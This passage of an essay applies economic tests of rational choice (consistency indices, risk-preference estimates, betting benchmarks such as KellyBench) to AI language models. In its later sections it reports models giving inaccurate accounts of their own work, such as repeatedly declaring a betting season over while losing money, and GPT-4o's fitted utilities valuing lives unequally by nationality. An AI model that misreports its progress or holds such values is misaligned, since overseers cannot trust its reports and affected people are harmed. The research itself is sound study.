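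Parfit could criticise Logan for wanting money he will never spend. Money is normally worth having for what it buys, and Parfit thinks it irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting. Logan could reply that he likes the idea of having a lot of money, as someone else might like the idea of parsley on the moon. That would be a reasonable defence if accumulating money were a hobby, but it is less convincing when he cares about nothing else.

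Logan's lack of other concerns is easier to criticise. If he had £100, he would accept a day of agony in return for a penny, because the penny raises the logarithm of his money and the agony doesn't lower it. This sounds worse than anything the man in the Tuesday example would do. But we assumed that Logan cares only about money, so he can't desperately want the pain to stop while it is happening. Like Indy on a Tuesday, he must feel pain without minding it, so Parfit's point about agony would not apply to him. A critic could still say that Logan ought to care about other people's suffering. Parfit suggests that this concern might be rationally required, but he leaves the question open.

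These complaints apply equally to Linda, who also has no plans for her money and cares about nothing else, so we can't use them to judge whether her straight line is better or worse than his curve. Parfit's cases of arbitrary concern don't help much here, since neither function has a sudden step like the one at 52 weeks or at one mile. Even a sudden step can be reasonable. The tenant who needed £200 by midnight cared about that exact sum because it would save her flat.

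If money is worth having only for what it buys, there is no correct amount for an agent who never spends it to care about the next pound. Someone who thinks each pound is worth something in itself might argue that Logan is wrong to care less about each extra pound as he gets richer, because one pound is just like another. Most people could reply that they buy the most important things first, so an extra pound does less for them when they are rich. Logan can't say this because he doesn't buy anything. The argument would therefore make Linda the rational one, which is the opposite of what her critics want.

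## Scoring people and AI models for consistency

Linda and Logan are consistent because the story gives them utility functions. With a real person or an AI model, an observer must check whether any utility function could fit the choices. Economists can do this without judging what the agent should want. They offer the agent a series of budgets at different prices and look for choices that contradict one another.

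Some tests of AI models assume that the model should have a particular goal. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores a model as more rational the more often it betrays its partner in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that the model should care only about its own payoff, which a consistency test does not.

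### Red and blue tickets

Suppose a shopper gets £12 a day that she can spend only on lottery tickets. Red and blue are equally likely to win, and every ticket of the winning colour pays £4. On Monday red tickets cost £1 and blue tickets £2. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round.

| Shopper | Buys on Monday | Buys on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 12 red | 12 blue |
| Logan, with no other money | 6 red, 3 blue | 3 red, 6 blue |
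| A third shopper | 6 blue | 5 red, 2 blue |

Linda buys whichever colour is cheaper, and Logan spends £6 on each. The third shopper's choices contradict each other. On Monday she chose six blue tickets, although five red and two blue would have cost her £9. On Tuesday she paid £12 for five red and two blue, although six blue would have cost £6. If she likes having more tickets, each choice implies that she prefers that day's tickets to the other day's.

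An agent that buys one basket when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the one it bought at least as much. These comparisons can form chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain leads from basket X to basket Y, the agent never buys Y when X costs less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function on which more is better. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem and similar ones to test AI models. He points out that if an agent passes, no further test of the same choices can show that it wasn't maximising something.

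Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly an agent fails. To compute it, we find how many of the comparisons we must ignore before the contradiction disappears. At a level of 0.9, for instance, we count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost at most 90% of what the agent spent.

The third shopper's Tuesday basket would have cost 9/12, or 75%, of her budget on Monday, and her Monday basket would have cost 50% of her budget on Tuesday. At any level from 75% upwards, both comparisons count, and they conflict. Just below 75%, only the Tuesday comparison counts, so there is no conflict. Her index is therefore 0.75. Linda and Logan both score 1.

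It is safer to treat the index as a measure of how large an agent's contradictions are than as a measure of how much money it wasted. People often take a score of 0.75 to mean that the agent wasted a quarter of its money, but Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index.

### Easy ways to score well

A shopper who spends a random share of her money on each colour contradicts herself only if she spends more than two thirds of it on the more expensive colour on both days. The chance of that is one in nine, so she has an 89% chance of a perfect score, and her average score is 0.98. A test with only two budgets hardly distinguishes her from Linda. More budgets, with prices that vary more, give her more opportunities to contradict herself.

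The index can also miss a contradiction completely. Suppose a shopper buys two red and five blue on Monday and four of each on Tuesday. Her Tuesday basket would have cost exactly £12 on Monday, the same as the basket she bought, and her Monday basket would have cost only £9 on Tuesday. These choices break the axiom, but her index is 1, because any reduction below 100%, however small, removes the Monday comparison. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget.

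A shopper who always buys red tickets gets a perfect score and deserves it, since she may like red. But if she wants money, her choice on Tuesday is dominated, because the same £12 would buy twice as many blue tickets with the same chance of winning. The index ignores the odds, so it would also give a perfect score to someone who bet on tails all evening in Haghani and Dewey's experiment.

A perfect score doesn't require much of a mind either. A one-line program that spends half of every budget on each colour would make the same purchases as Logan. The score doesn't depend on whether the shopper's aims are good, so someone buying poison for her neighbours could score as well as someone buying them food.

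### Dutch households and GPT-3.5

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test of this kind with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds on a computer, participants divided a budget between two accounts at new prices. Only one account would pay out, and each had an even chance of being chosen. The researchers paid each participant for one round picked at random.

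The average index was 0.881. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower, so the 25 budgets were a reasonably demanding test. Younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent on average. Choi and colleagues also tested each person's choices together with a mirror image that swapped the two accounts, so that someone who always favoured one account would contradict herself.

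People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. This suggests that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't make wealth the standard of rationality.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, sharing with another person, and food. Andrews reports that its average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in comparable experiments.

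GPT-3.5's 0.997 and the Dutch 0.881 come from different tests, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 was more rational than the Dutch. The comparison with people who did similar tasks is fairer, and GPT-3.5 does seem to have divided a budget between two goods more consistently than they did. However, Chen and colleagues found that its scores depended on how they worded the choices. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its consistency.

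### Harder tests

People get tired after a few dozen budgets, but a computer can cheaply ask a model thousands of questions. Andrews therefore suggests testing models with more goods and more budgets, describing the same problem in several ways, and counting conflicting answers as violations. Developers could also train a model to reduce its violations without telling it what to prefer. His paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own.

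He applies the same idea to beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain. Someone could sell it a ticket that pays £50 if it rains, for £30, and one that pays £50 if it doesn't, for £25. The model would pay £55 and get back £50 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a guaranteed loss is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. The loss as a share of the tickets' combined payouts, here £5 out of £100, or 5%, measures the inconsistency.

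A model could have coherent beliefs and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them. In 2015, Echenique and Saito worked out the conditions under which a series of choices like the ticket purchases fits a single set of beliefs and a single concave utility function of money. Andrews had found no published use of their test on a language model. Even this test doesn't require the agent's beliefs to match the stated odds, so a shopper who always bought red could pass if they were almost certain red would win.

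### Twelve models choose investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) contains the most detailed evidence about models and risk. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

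A language model scores every word or fragment that could come next, and a higher score makes that option more probable. The gap between the scores for "A" and "B" therefore shows how strongly the model favours one portfolio. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly in seven models whose internals are public. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the probabilities by repeating each question.

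They then checked six conditions, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What a perfect score requires | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always answering with one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Being equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
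| Transitivity | Having no cycles among three portfolios | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122–0.920 |

A consistent agent that enjoyed risk could fail monotonicity, so that test doesn't purely measure consistency. The low scores for reflexivity come from favouring a particular position in the list. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects choices between different ones. In the seven public models, position alone never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that were about equally good by the model's own estimated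 preferences.

For most of the other conditions, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. This is sensible if the aim is to find an underlying preference. But users will usually ask a model a question in only one order, so the answers they get will reflect the habit as well as the preference.

The last row of the table looks worse than it is. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time, and 99.9% of the time once a bad third option is available. Its behaviour has hardly changed, but it scores 0.18 because the odds have gone from 99:1 to 999:1. A model that goes from 50% to 60% scores 0.80. The measure penalises decisive models, and a model that always chose at random would get a perfect score. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of a model to have the same attitude to risk but different degrees of decisiveness, the average score fell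 from 0.95 for the least decisive to 0.50 for the most.

### Are the models more like Linda or Logan?

Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with one number, β. They assume the model values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ is its standard deviation, both in percent. Linda's β would be 0. If Logan invested all his money, his β would be about 0.005, because the logarithm of 1 + *r*/100 is roughly proportional to *r* − 0.005*r*² when the return *r* is not too large.

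All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011, so some were less risk-averse than Logan and some more. A model choosing between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation should take the riskier one if its β is below about 0.0046. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B), at 0.0033, should therefore take the riskier portfolio, and Google's Gemma 2 (9B), at 0.0079, should take the safer one.

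Some of these estimates changed a great deal when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question for the public models, once as a terse list of the figures and once as a paraphrase in full sentences.

| Model | β, original wording | β, terse list | β, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
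| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 resembles Logan under all three wordings. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) is much more cautious than Logan under the original wording and almost indistinguishable from Linda when given a terse list. Yet it scored at least 0.979 for transitivity under every wording, so its preferences seem orderly within each one, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares its answers across wordings.

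Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their thinking before choosing, and the estimated position bias grew in all four. In Qwen 3 (8B), the bias also switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

### Training a model to be like Linda

The same researchers then gave Llama 3.1 (8B) a new attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, or adjusting its weights with further examples. They chose a β, calculated how strongly an agent with that β should favour one portfolio in each pair, and trained the model to match. They trained one version with a target β of 0.0001, close to Linda's, and another with a target of 0.0045, close to Logan's.

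On new pairs, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster's standard errors put both targets outside the 95% confidence intervals, though they say both fall inside. The misses are too small to matter in practice. Both versions always preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects, and both scored above 0.98 for reflexivity, compared with 0.84 before. The version like Logan had cycles in 5 of 120 sets of three, and the version like Linda had none.

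The high scores show that a developer can train the same model into a consistent agent with either attitude to risk. A consistency score would give no reason to prefer one to the other. The scores don't show that a clear aim is enough to produce consistency, because the training also penalised position bias, cycles and the influence of bad third options. The rewording checks covered only the original models, so it is unknown whether the new preferences would hold if the options were presented as a terse list.

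### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function covering almost everything an agent might want, not just portfolios. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 AI models which they preferred from pairs of them. They usually asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers.

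The largest models had preference cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for an agent that chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

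Some of the preferences were ugly. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Within each nationality, its utility rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lives, so it resembled Logan in that respect. A well-fitting curve would be a strange reason to call the model rational about lives.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each kept the same rankings when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained typing errors, used different wordings and option labels, or appeared in the middle of long software logs. The rankings stayed highly correlated. This is better evidence of stability than results from a single wording, but two sets of utilities can correlate closely and still rank many nearly tied options differently.

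The models sometimes chose the first option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when a model can't answer "neither". For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The portfolio results support this interpretation, since position mattered most there when the options were about equally good.

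### The critics' experiments

Cycles are rare when the outcomes are easy to tell apart, because agents seldom waver between them. To test finer differences, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from the same list and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, for seven versions in all. Suppose a model would rather have a country cut pollution than build a museum. If it also prefers a deeper cut to a shallower one, it should choose the deeper cut over the museum at least as often as it chooses the shallower cut over the museum.

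The researchers compared each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, this happened in only 59.5% of cases on average. The models can't have misunderstood the ladders, because they chose the higher of two steps about 97% of the time when comparing them directly, so their choices against the fixed statements conflicted with their own rankings of the steps.

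This test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as failure. A curve that never fell could account for about 93% of the variation in the average model's choices, so most of the disorder was local. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that ignored the differences between steps would never show a fall in preference and would always pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so part of that score may reflect indifference to the changes.

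Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models scored lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most, and highest on protecting life and species.

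A model's ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the utilities of seven models, and the estimates predicted 94.4% of choices not used to make them. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

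Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. The sponsor also affected their writing, which was worse when the prize was plainly harmful.

An employee who liked the prize but didn't believe in the competition might behave the same way, so the result doesn't prove that the preferences are empty. But it counts against treating a fitted utility function as what drives a model's behaviour. A good fit shows how the model answers a particular kind of question.

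A similar problem arises when people use a model to estimate someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, she should need £10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The answers were estimates of other people's preferences, so they aren't evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

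### Whose utility function is it?

To compare a model with a person, a tester has to decide which answers belong to the same agent. The Dutch participants each answered 25 questions in one sitting and could remember what they had chosen. Buchanan and Foster put every question to a model in a fresh session, so it couldn't see its earlier answers. In that respect the model had the harder task, though it had the advantage that it couldn't get bored.

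Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role, such as a household shopper, and requiring consistency only within that role. This is reasonable because a model can play characters who want very different things, and it isn't irrational for its preferences to change with the character. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, the correlation between the two sets of utilities was only 0.13.

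But actors also have preferences when they aren't playing a role, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is how it answers when nobody has given it one. Under those conditions, changing the layout of the question moved Llama 3.1 (8B) from extreme caution to near indifference to risk, so it would be arbitrary to treat the answers from one layout as the model's real preferences. The evidence for a stable attitude to risk is stronger for Gemma 4, at least for portfolios and single-letter answers. For the much wider range of outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, the evidence supports a rough ranking that predicts most answers, but not one precise utility function that holds in every context.

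A high score can justify saying that a model was more consistent than a group of people on the same task with the same wording. Calling the model more rational would also require evidence that its consistency survives rewording, that its beliefs are reasonable and that it acts on its preferences. For someone like Parfit, the judgement would also depend on what those preferences were.

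## Tests that presuppose what the agent should want

A consistency test gives Linda and Logan the same perfect score. Many comparisons of people and AI models instead score choices against a fixed standard, which the two bettors can't both meet. In the 60% game, a tester who expects everyone to maximise their average payoff will give Linda full marks and fail Logan. A tester who expects everyone to aim for the fastest growth will do the opposite. One who compares them with typical human players, many of whom bet on tails in Haghani and Dewey's experiment, may fail both.

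A low test score is easiest to interpret when someone has given the agent a goal. An agent that agrees to grow a sum of money and then loses it all has done the job badly. If nobody gave the agent a goal, a low score may show only that it doesn't share the tester's goal.

### Three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices, and then the same choices with losses in place of gains. The prompts for the models described two options and asked for "A" or "B", sometimes with an explanation, but didn't mention an objective. The researchers compared the models with the human participants and with an imaginary agent that, like Linda, always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

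| Option A | Option B | Linda | Logan with $100 | Logan with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A | B | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A | B | A |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B | B | B |

None of these options is dominated, because in each pair one option pays more and the other is more likely to pay. So no single answer is a mistake under every utility function. Logan disagrees with Linda twice if he has $100 and never if he has $10,000. By this standard, an inheritance would make him more rational without changing his utility function.

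The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, chose much as Linda would. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with hers at between 0.86 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 0.14 for the human participants. None of the leading models chose much like the human participants either. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them. Ge and colleagues think the human participants' correlation with Linda was probably so low because the study used gambles that bring out the differences between people and the standard theory, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of how people choose.

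The paper describes the reasoning models as tending towards rational behaviour. A safer conclusion from this evidence is that they tend towards linear utility, or that they assumed the question was about averages. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that this behaviour comes mostly from training in mathematical reasoning. A model with that training may treat any question containing payoffs and probabilities as an exercise in finding the larger average, which is a fair guess when nobody has stated an aim.

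One of the study's consistency measures also depends on Linda's preferences. An agent gets full marks if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. Linda does this in the second pair, where she gambles on winning $5,000 but would rather lose $3,500 for certain than take an 80% chance of losing $5,000. A more cautious player, who has $6,000 and whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, takes the certain $3,500 whether it is a gain or a loss. Her single utility function accounts for both choices, but she scores zero for the pair.

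Other results are harder to excuse. The conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers listed the same two options in the opposite order. It's difficult to think of an aim that would make this sensible, unless the model is nearly indifferent between the options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved most models closer to Linda, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved the conversational models away again.

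The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. All the leading models then became less like Linda, and the conversational ones became much less like Linda. Some of this change may be reasonable, because 20 results can't separate a 33% chance from a 34% chance, and an unlucky sample can make the better option look worse.

### A ticket that loses value when its prizes grow

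Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payout. They compared the bids with that average and with the low sums people usually offer. Again, nobody told the models to maximise anything.

Each model answered at two settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models named a finite sum, and the median bid was $10. With the variation turned off, 25 named one, and the median was $20. These answers would fail a test that required the highest average payoff, but they look sensible. Logan would bid $10 if he had about $500.

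Huang and colleagues then stopped the prizes from growing after 20 tosses, which lowered the average payout to $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid about $21. The researchers call this "computationally rational" rather than human-like, because they would expect people to offer less once the largest prizes were gone.

This pattern has a more serious problem, which doesn't depend on what people do. The full game pays at least as much as the shortened one however the coin lands, so nobody who likes money should bid more for the shortened game. But if the median bid for the full game was $10, at least 14 models bid $10 or less for it, and at least 12 of those must also have bid about $21 for the shortened game, since 26 models did. If such a model would also sell a full ticket for $11, a trader could buy that ticket and sell the model a shortened one for $20, leaving the model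 with a worse ticket and $9 less.

A defender could say that the models distrusted anyone who offered unlimited prizes. A tester could check this by telling the models that a reliable bank guarantees every payment. It seems more likely that the models recognised a famous puzzle and gave the customary small answer, then calculated an answer when the puzzle changed. Under either explanation, the $10 bid alone was not evidence of a mistake, since the conflict appeared only when the researchers changed the payoffs.

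They also varied how much money the model was supposed to have, from $100 to $10,000, and many bids hardly changed. Logan would raise his bid from $7.80 to $14.24. But an agent whose caution doesn't depend on its wealth would bid the same in both cases, so a model whose bids hardly change differs from Logan and from most people, but isn't necessarily making an error.

Finally, the researchers told the models to answer from a human perspective. This often lowered the bids but left most of the other patterns in place. It also changed the task, because a model answering for itself can have any attitude to risk, while a model told to answer as a person would can be wrong about how a person would answer.

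### Questions about beliefs and questions about preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested several families of models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, the answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced, but in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer.

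An example shows why these results need separate treatment. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and has just landed tails three times. If a tester asks a model for the chance of heads on the next toss, the correct answer is 60%, and having unusual wants doesn't justify answering 80%. If she asks whether the model would rather have $55 or a ticket that pays $100 on heads, the right choice depends on what the model wants. Linda takes the ticket, which is worth $60 on average, and Logan takes the $55 if he has only $100.

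The rational answer in a belief task follows from the evidence and the laws of probability, so a model that misses it has made a mistake. In a preference task, a model can become more "human-like" in two ways. It might become more cautious, as Logan is, which is not a fault. Or it might pick up the human habit of changing its mind when somebody rewords the same choice, which is a fault in people too. A rationality score that combined belief and preference tasks could fall because a model had become more cautious, even while its beliefs were improving.

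Bini and colleagues also found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. This is an improvement for beliefs, but for preferences it depends on how the model interpreted "rational". The instruction helped if the model stopped making contradictory choices. A model that merely switched from Logan's choices to Linda's adopted a different aim because the instruction implied that the tester wanted one.

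### Doubling $100 on a slot machine

Sometimes a tester assigns an agent one aim and then judges it by another. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave four models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, an average return of 90 cents per dollar staked. In every round, a model could bet or stop and keep its money. The researchers used a basic prompt telling the models to be "rational and strategic", and made 32 versions of it by adding every possible combination of five further statements, from none to all five.

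When every bet had to be $10, the models almost never went bankrupt. When they could choose how much to bet, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4.1-mini to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 21%. The bet limit itself explains part of this gap, because a player who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and with fixed bets the models stopped after two to six rounds on average.

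Lee and colleagues also scored the models on an "irrationality index", a weighted sum of the average share of the balance staked (weight 0.4), the proportion of losses after which the model raised its bet (0.3), and the proportion of bets that used at least half the balance (0.3). The index does not depend on the model's goal, although half of the prompts explicitly set the goal of doubling its money to $200.

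An agent that cares only about reaching $200 should make large bets, because the odds are against it and more bets tend to mean more losses. Its best plan is to bet just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything if it has less than that. This plan starts with a $50 bet and succeeds about 45% of the time, compared with about 26% for betting $10 at a time. Yet an agent that followed the plan, won its first bet and stopped would score 0.5 on the index, nearly twice Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 0.265.

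If the model simply wants money, the position is reversed. Linda and Logan would both walk away at once, because every bet loses money on average. Another statement in the prompts told the models that their "primary directive" was to maximise rewards, and this made them gamble more. Unless they took "rewards" to mean the machine's prizes, they were pursuing that aim badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when free to choose its stake, played 27.5 rounds on average and lost about $52 of its $100.

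The bankruptcy rates are averages over prompts that called for bold bets and prompts that didn't, so they don't measure how often a model erred. Bankruptcies also rose almost linearly with the number of statements in the prompt, but longer prompts were more likely to include the target or the order to maximise rewards. Those statements called for bold bets, so the rise isn't clear evidence for Lee and colleagues' suggestion that complexity itself drives irrational gambling.

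Individual games can be more revealing. In one, a GPT model had $260 and announced a target of $400. A stake of $70 would have taken it to exactly $400 if it won and left it with $190 if it lost. It instead staked all $260, which had the same 30% chance of reaching the target but would leave it with nothing if it lost. It won, then staked the resulting $780 and went bankrupt. No attitude to risk makes sense of these bets if the model's goal was to reach the target it announced.

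In a further experiment, the researchers searched a smaller model, Llama 3.1 (8B), for patterns of internal activity that differed between games that ended in bankruptcy and games the model quit. Inserting the patterns typical of quitting raised its rate of quitting by nearly 30%. This is good evidence that the patterns influence its behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model had been playing badly, since quitting is right for an agent that wants money and wrong for one that needs $200.

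### A football season with £220

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this trouble because its scoring matches the goal it assigns. It gave five models £220 each to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. The models had decades of past results and odds, detailed player statistics, and a computer for building forecasting programs. Their task was to maximise the long-term growth of their money, and after each matchday they received a reward equal to the change in its logarithm. Linda would therefore have to bet like Logan if she took this job.

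The models also had to follow a rules-based strategy instead of intuition, or they would lose everything. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny. Someone with no ability to forecast football could therefore bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays and finish with at least £218.80, a loss of at most about half a percent.

Each model played the season five times, and all five did worse than that on average.

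| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankruptcies in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

The table ranks the models by average money, which is Linda's measure. Under the assigned measure, a single bankruptcy makes a model's average minus infinity, so the last three models would tie.

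For comparison, a person with two years' experience of modelling football spent a week on a strategy and made 5.1% from 39 bets. An AI researcher who knew nothing about betting lost 4.3%. Each result comes from one person in one season, and by the first person's own estimates, the winning strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. The results suggest that a careful person could do better than the models, but they don't show how much better. The models are all from early 2026 or before, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

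The losses come from mistaken forecasts, not from a taste for risk. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bet placed without special knowledge loses about 5p in the pound on average, and neither Linda nor Logan would stake more than the compulsory penny on it. The models bet more because they expected to beat the bookmakers, but on the bets they placed, the forecasts of all five were less accurate on average than the bookmakers' odds.

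On the opening day, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The odds implied 12.5%. The model staked £17 on Burnley, a cautious bet that was a quarter of what the Kelly formula recommends for that forecast. Burnley lost 3–0. The fault was in the forecast, though someone who saw only the stake might have blamed the model's attitude to risk.

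An agent may not adopt the goal it is assigned. A waiter who ignores the customers and reads a novel is bad at his job, but he may be doing what he wants. His employer can reasonably complain whether or not he is, but to call him irrational, she would need to know that he was trying to serve the customers or had some other aim that his behaviour frustrated. The same applies to a model that neglects the task in its prompt.

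### Separating a different aim from a lack of skill

A tester can largely tell these cases apart by stating the objective before the test, looking for dominated choices, changing the payoffs to see whether the behaviour changes with them, and comparing the agent's stated plan with what it does. *KellyBench* is a good study to try this on because the researchers read the models' reasoning and code as well as their results.

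The objective has to include any restrictions. The season had finished before the developers trained these models, so their training data may have included some of the results. GPT-5.4 once wrote that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but that it must rely on its forecasting program. It was following a rule in its instructions, although ignoring a known result would be absurd if money were all that counted.

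Looking for dominated choices is less conclusive here than in a coin game, because almost any football bet might win. A tester can still look for bets that were bad by the agent's own estimates. In one run that ended in bankruptcy, Gemini deliberately relaxed its rules to accept bets on which it expected to lose up to 10% of the stake. Its assigned goal was Logan's, but this would have been a mistake under Linda's too, because it could have bet a penny instead.

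The researchers didn't change the payoffs, but they could. An agent that understood its task should find more bets worth taking if they removed the bookmakers' margin, and fewer if they doubled it. They could also offer a large prize for finishing the season with £440, which would make bigger stakes sensible. A model that responded correctly to each change would show skill, whatever it did in the original game. One that placed the same bets throughout would be either following a routine or caring about something other than money.

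Comparing an agent's plans with its actions gives the clearest answer. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating a quarter of the Kelly stake. In one run it failed to use the function because it sent about 50 garbled commands in a row, one of which bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. In another run it wrote 39 times that the season was over while its money fell from £220 to £40.

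In a single run, GLM-5 wrote three documents that correctly explained why it was losing. It identified its fixed assumption that a quarter of matches end in draws as one cause, but didn't correct it. In seven of the 25 runs, the model made Kelly calculations that it never used when placing its bets, and in eight it declared the season finished too early. An agent that explains its own mistake and then repeats it is probably not skilfully pursuing some other aim.

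Some gaps between plan and action are easier to defend. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly betting at length and then staked a flat 4–8% of its money in most runs. A simple rule can be a sensible precaution for someone who doubts her forecasts. In another run, the same model worked out that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmakers' and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. Given that finding, this was the right way to protect its money, though a tester who wanted bold betting would mark it down.

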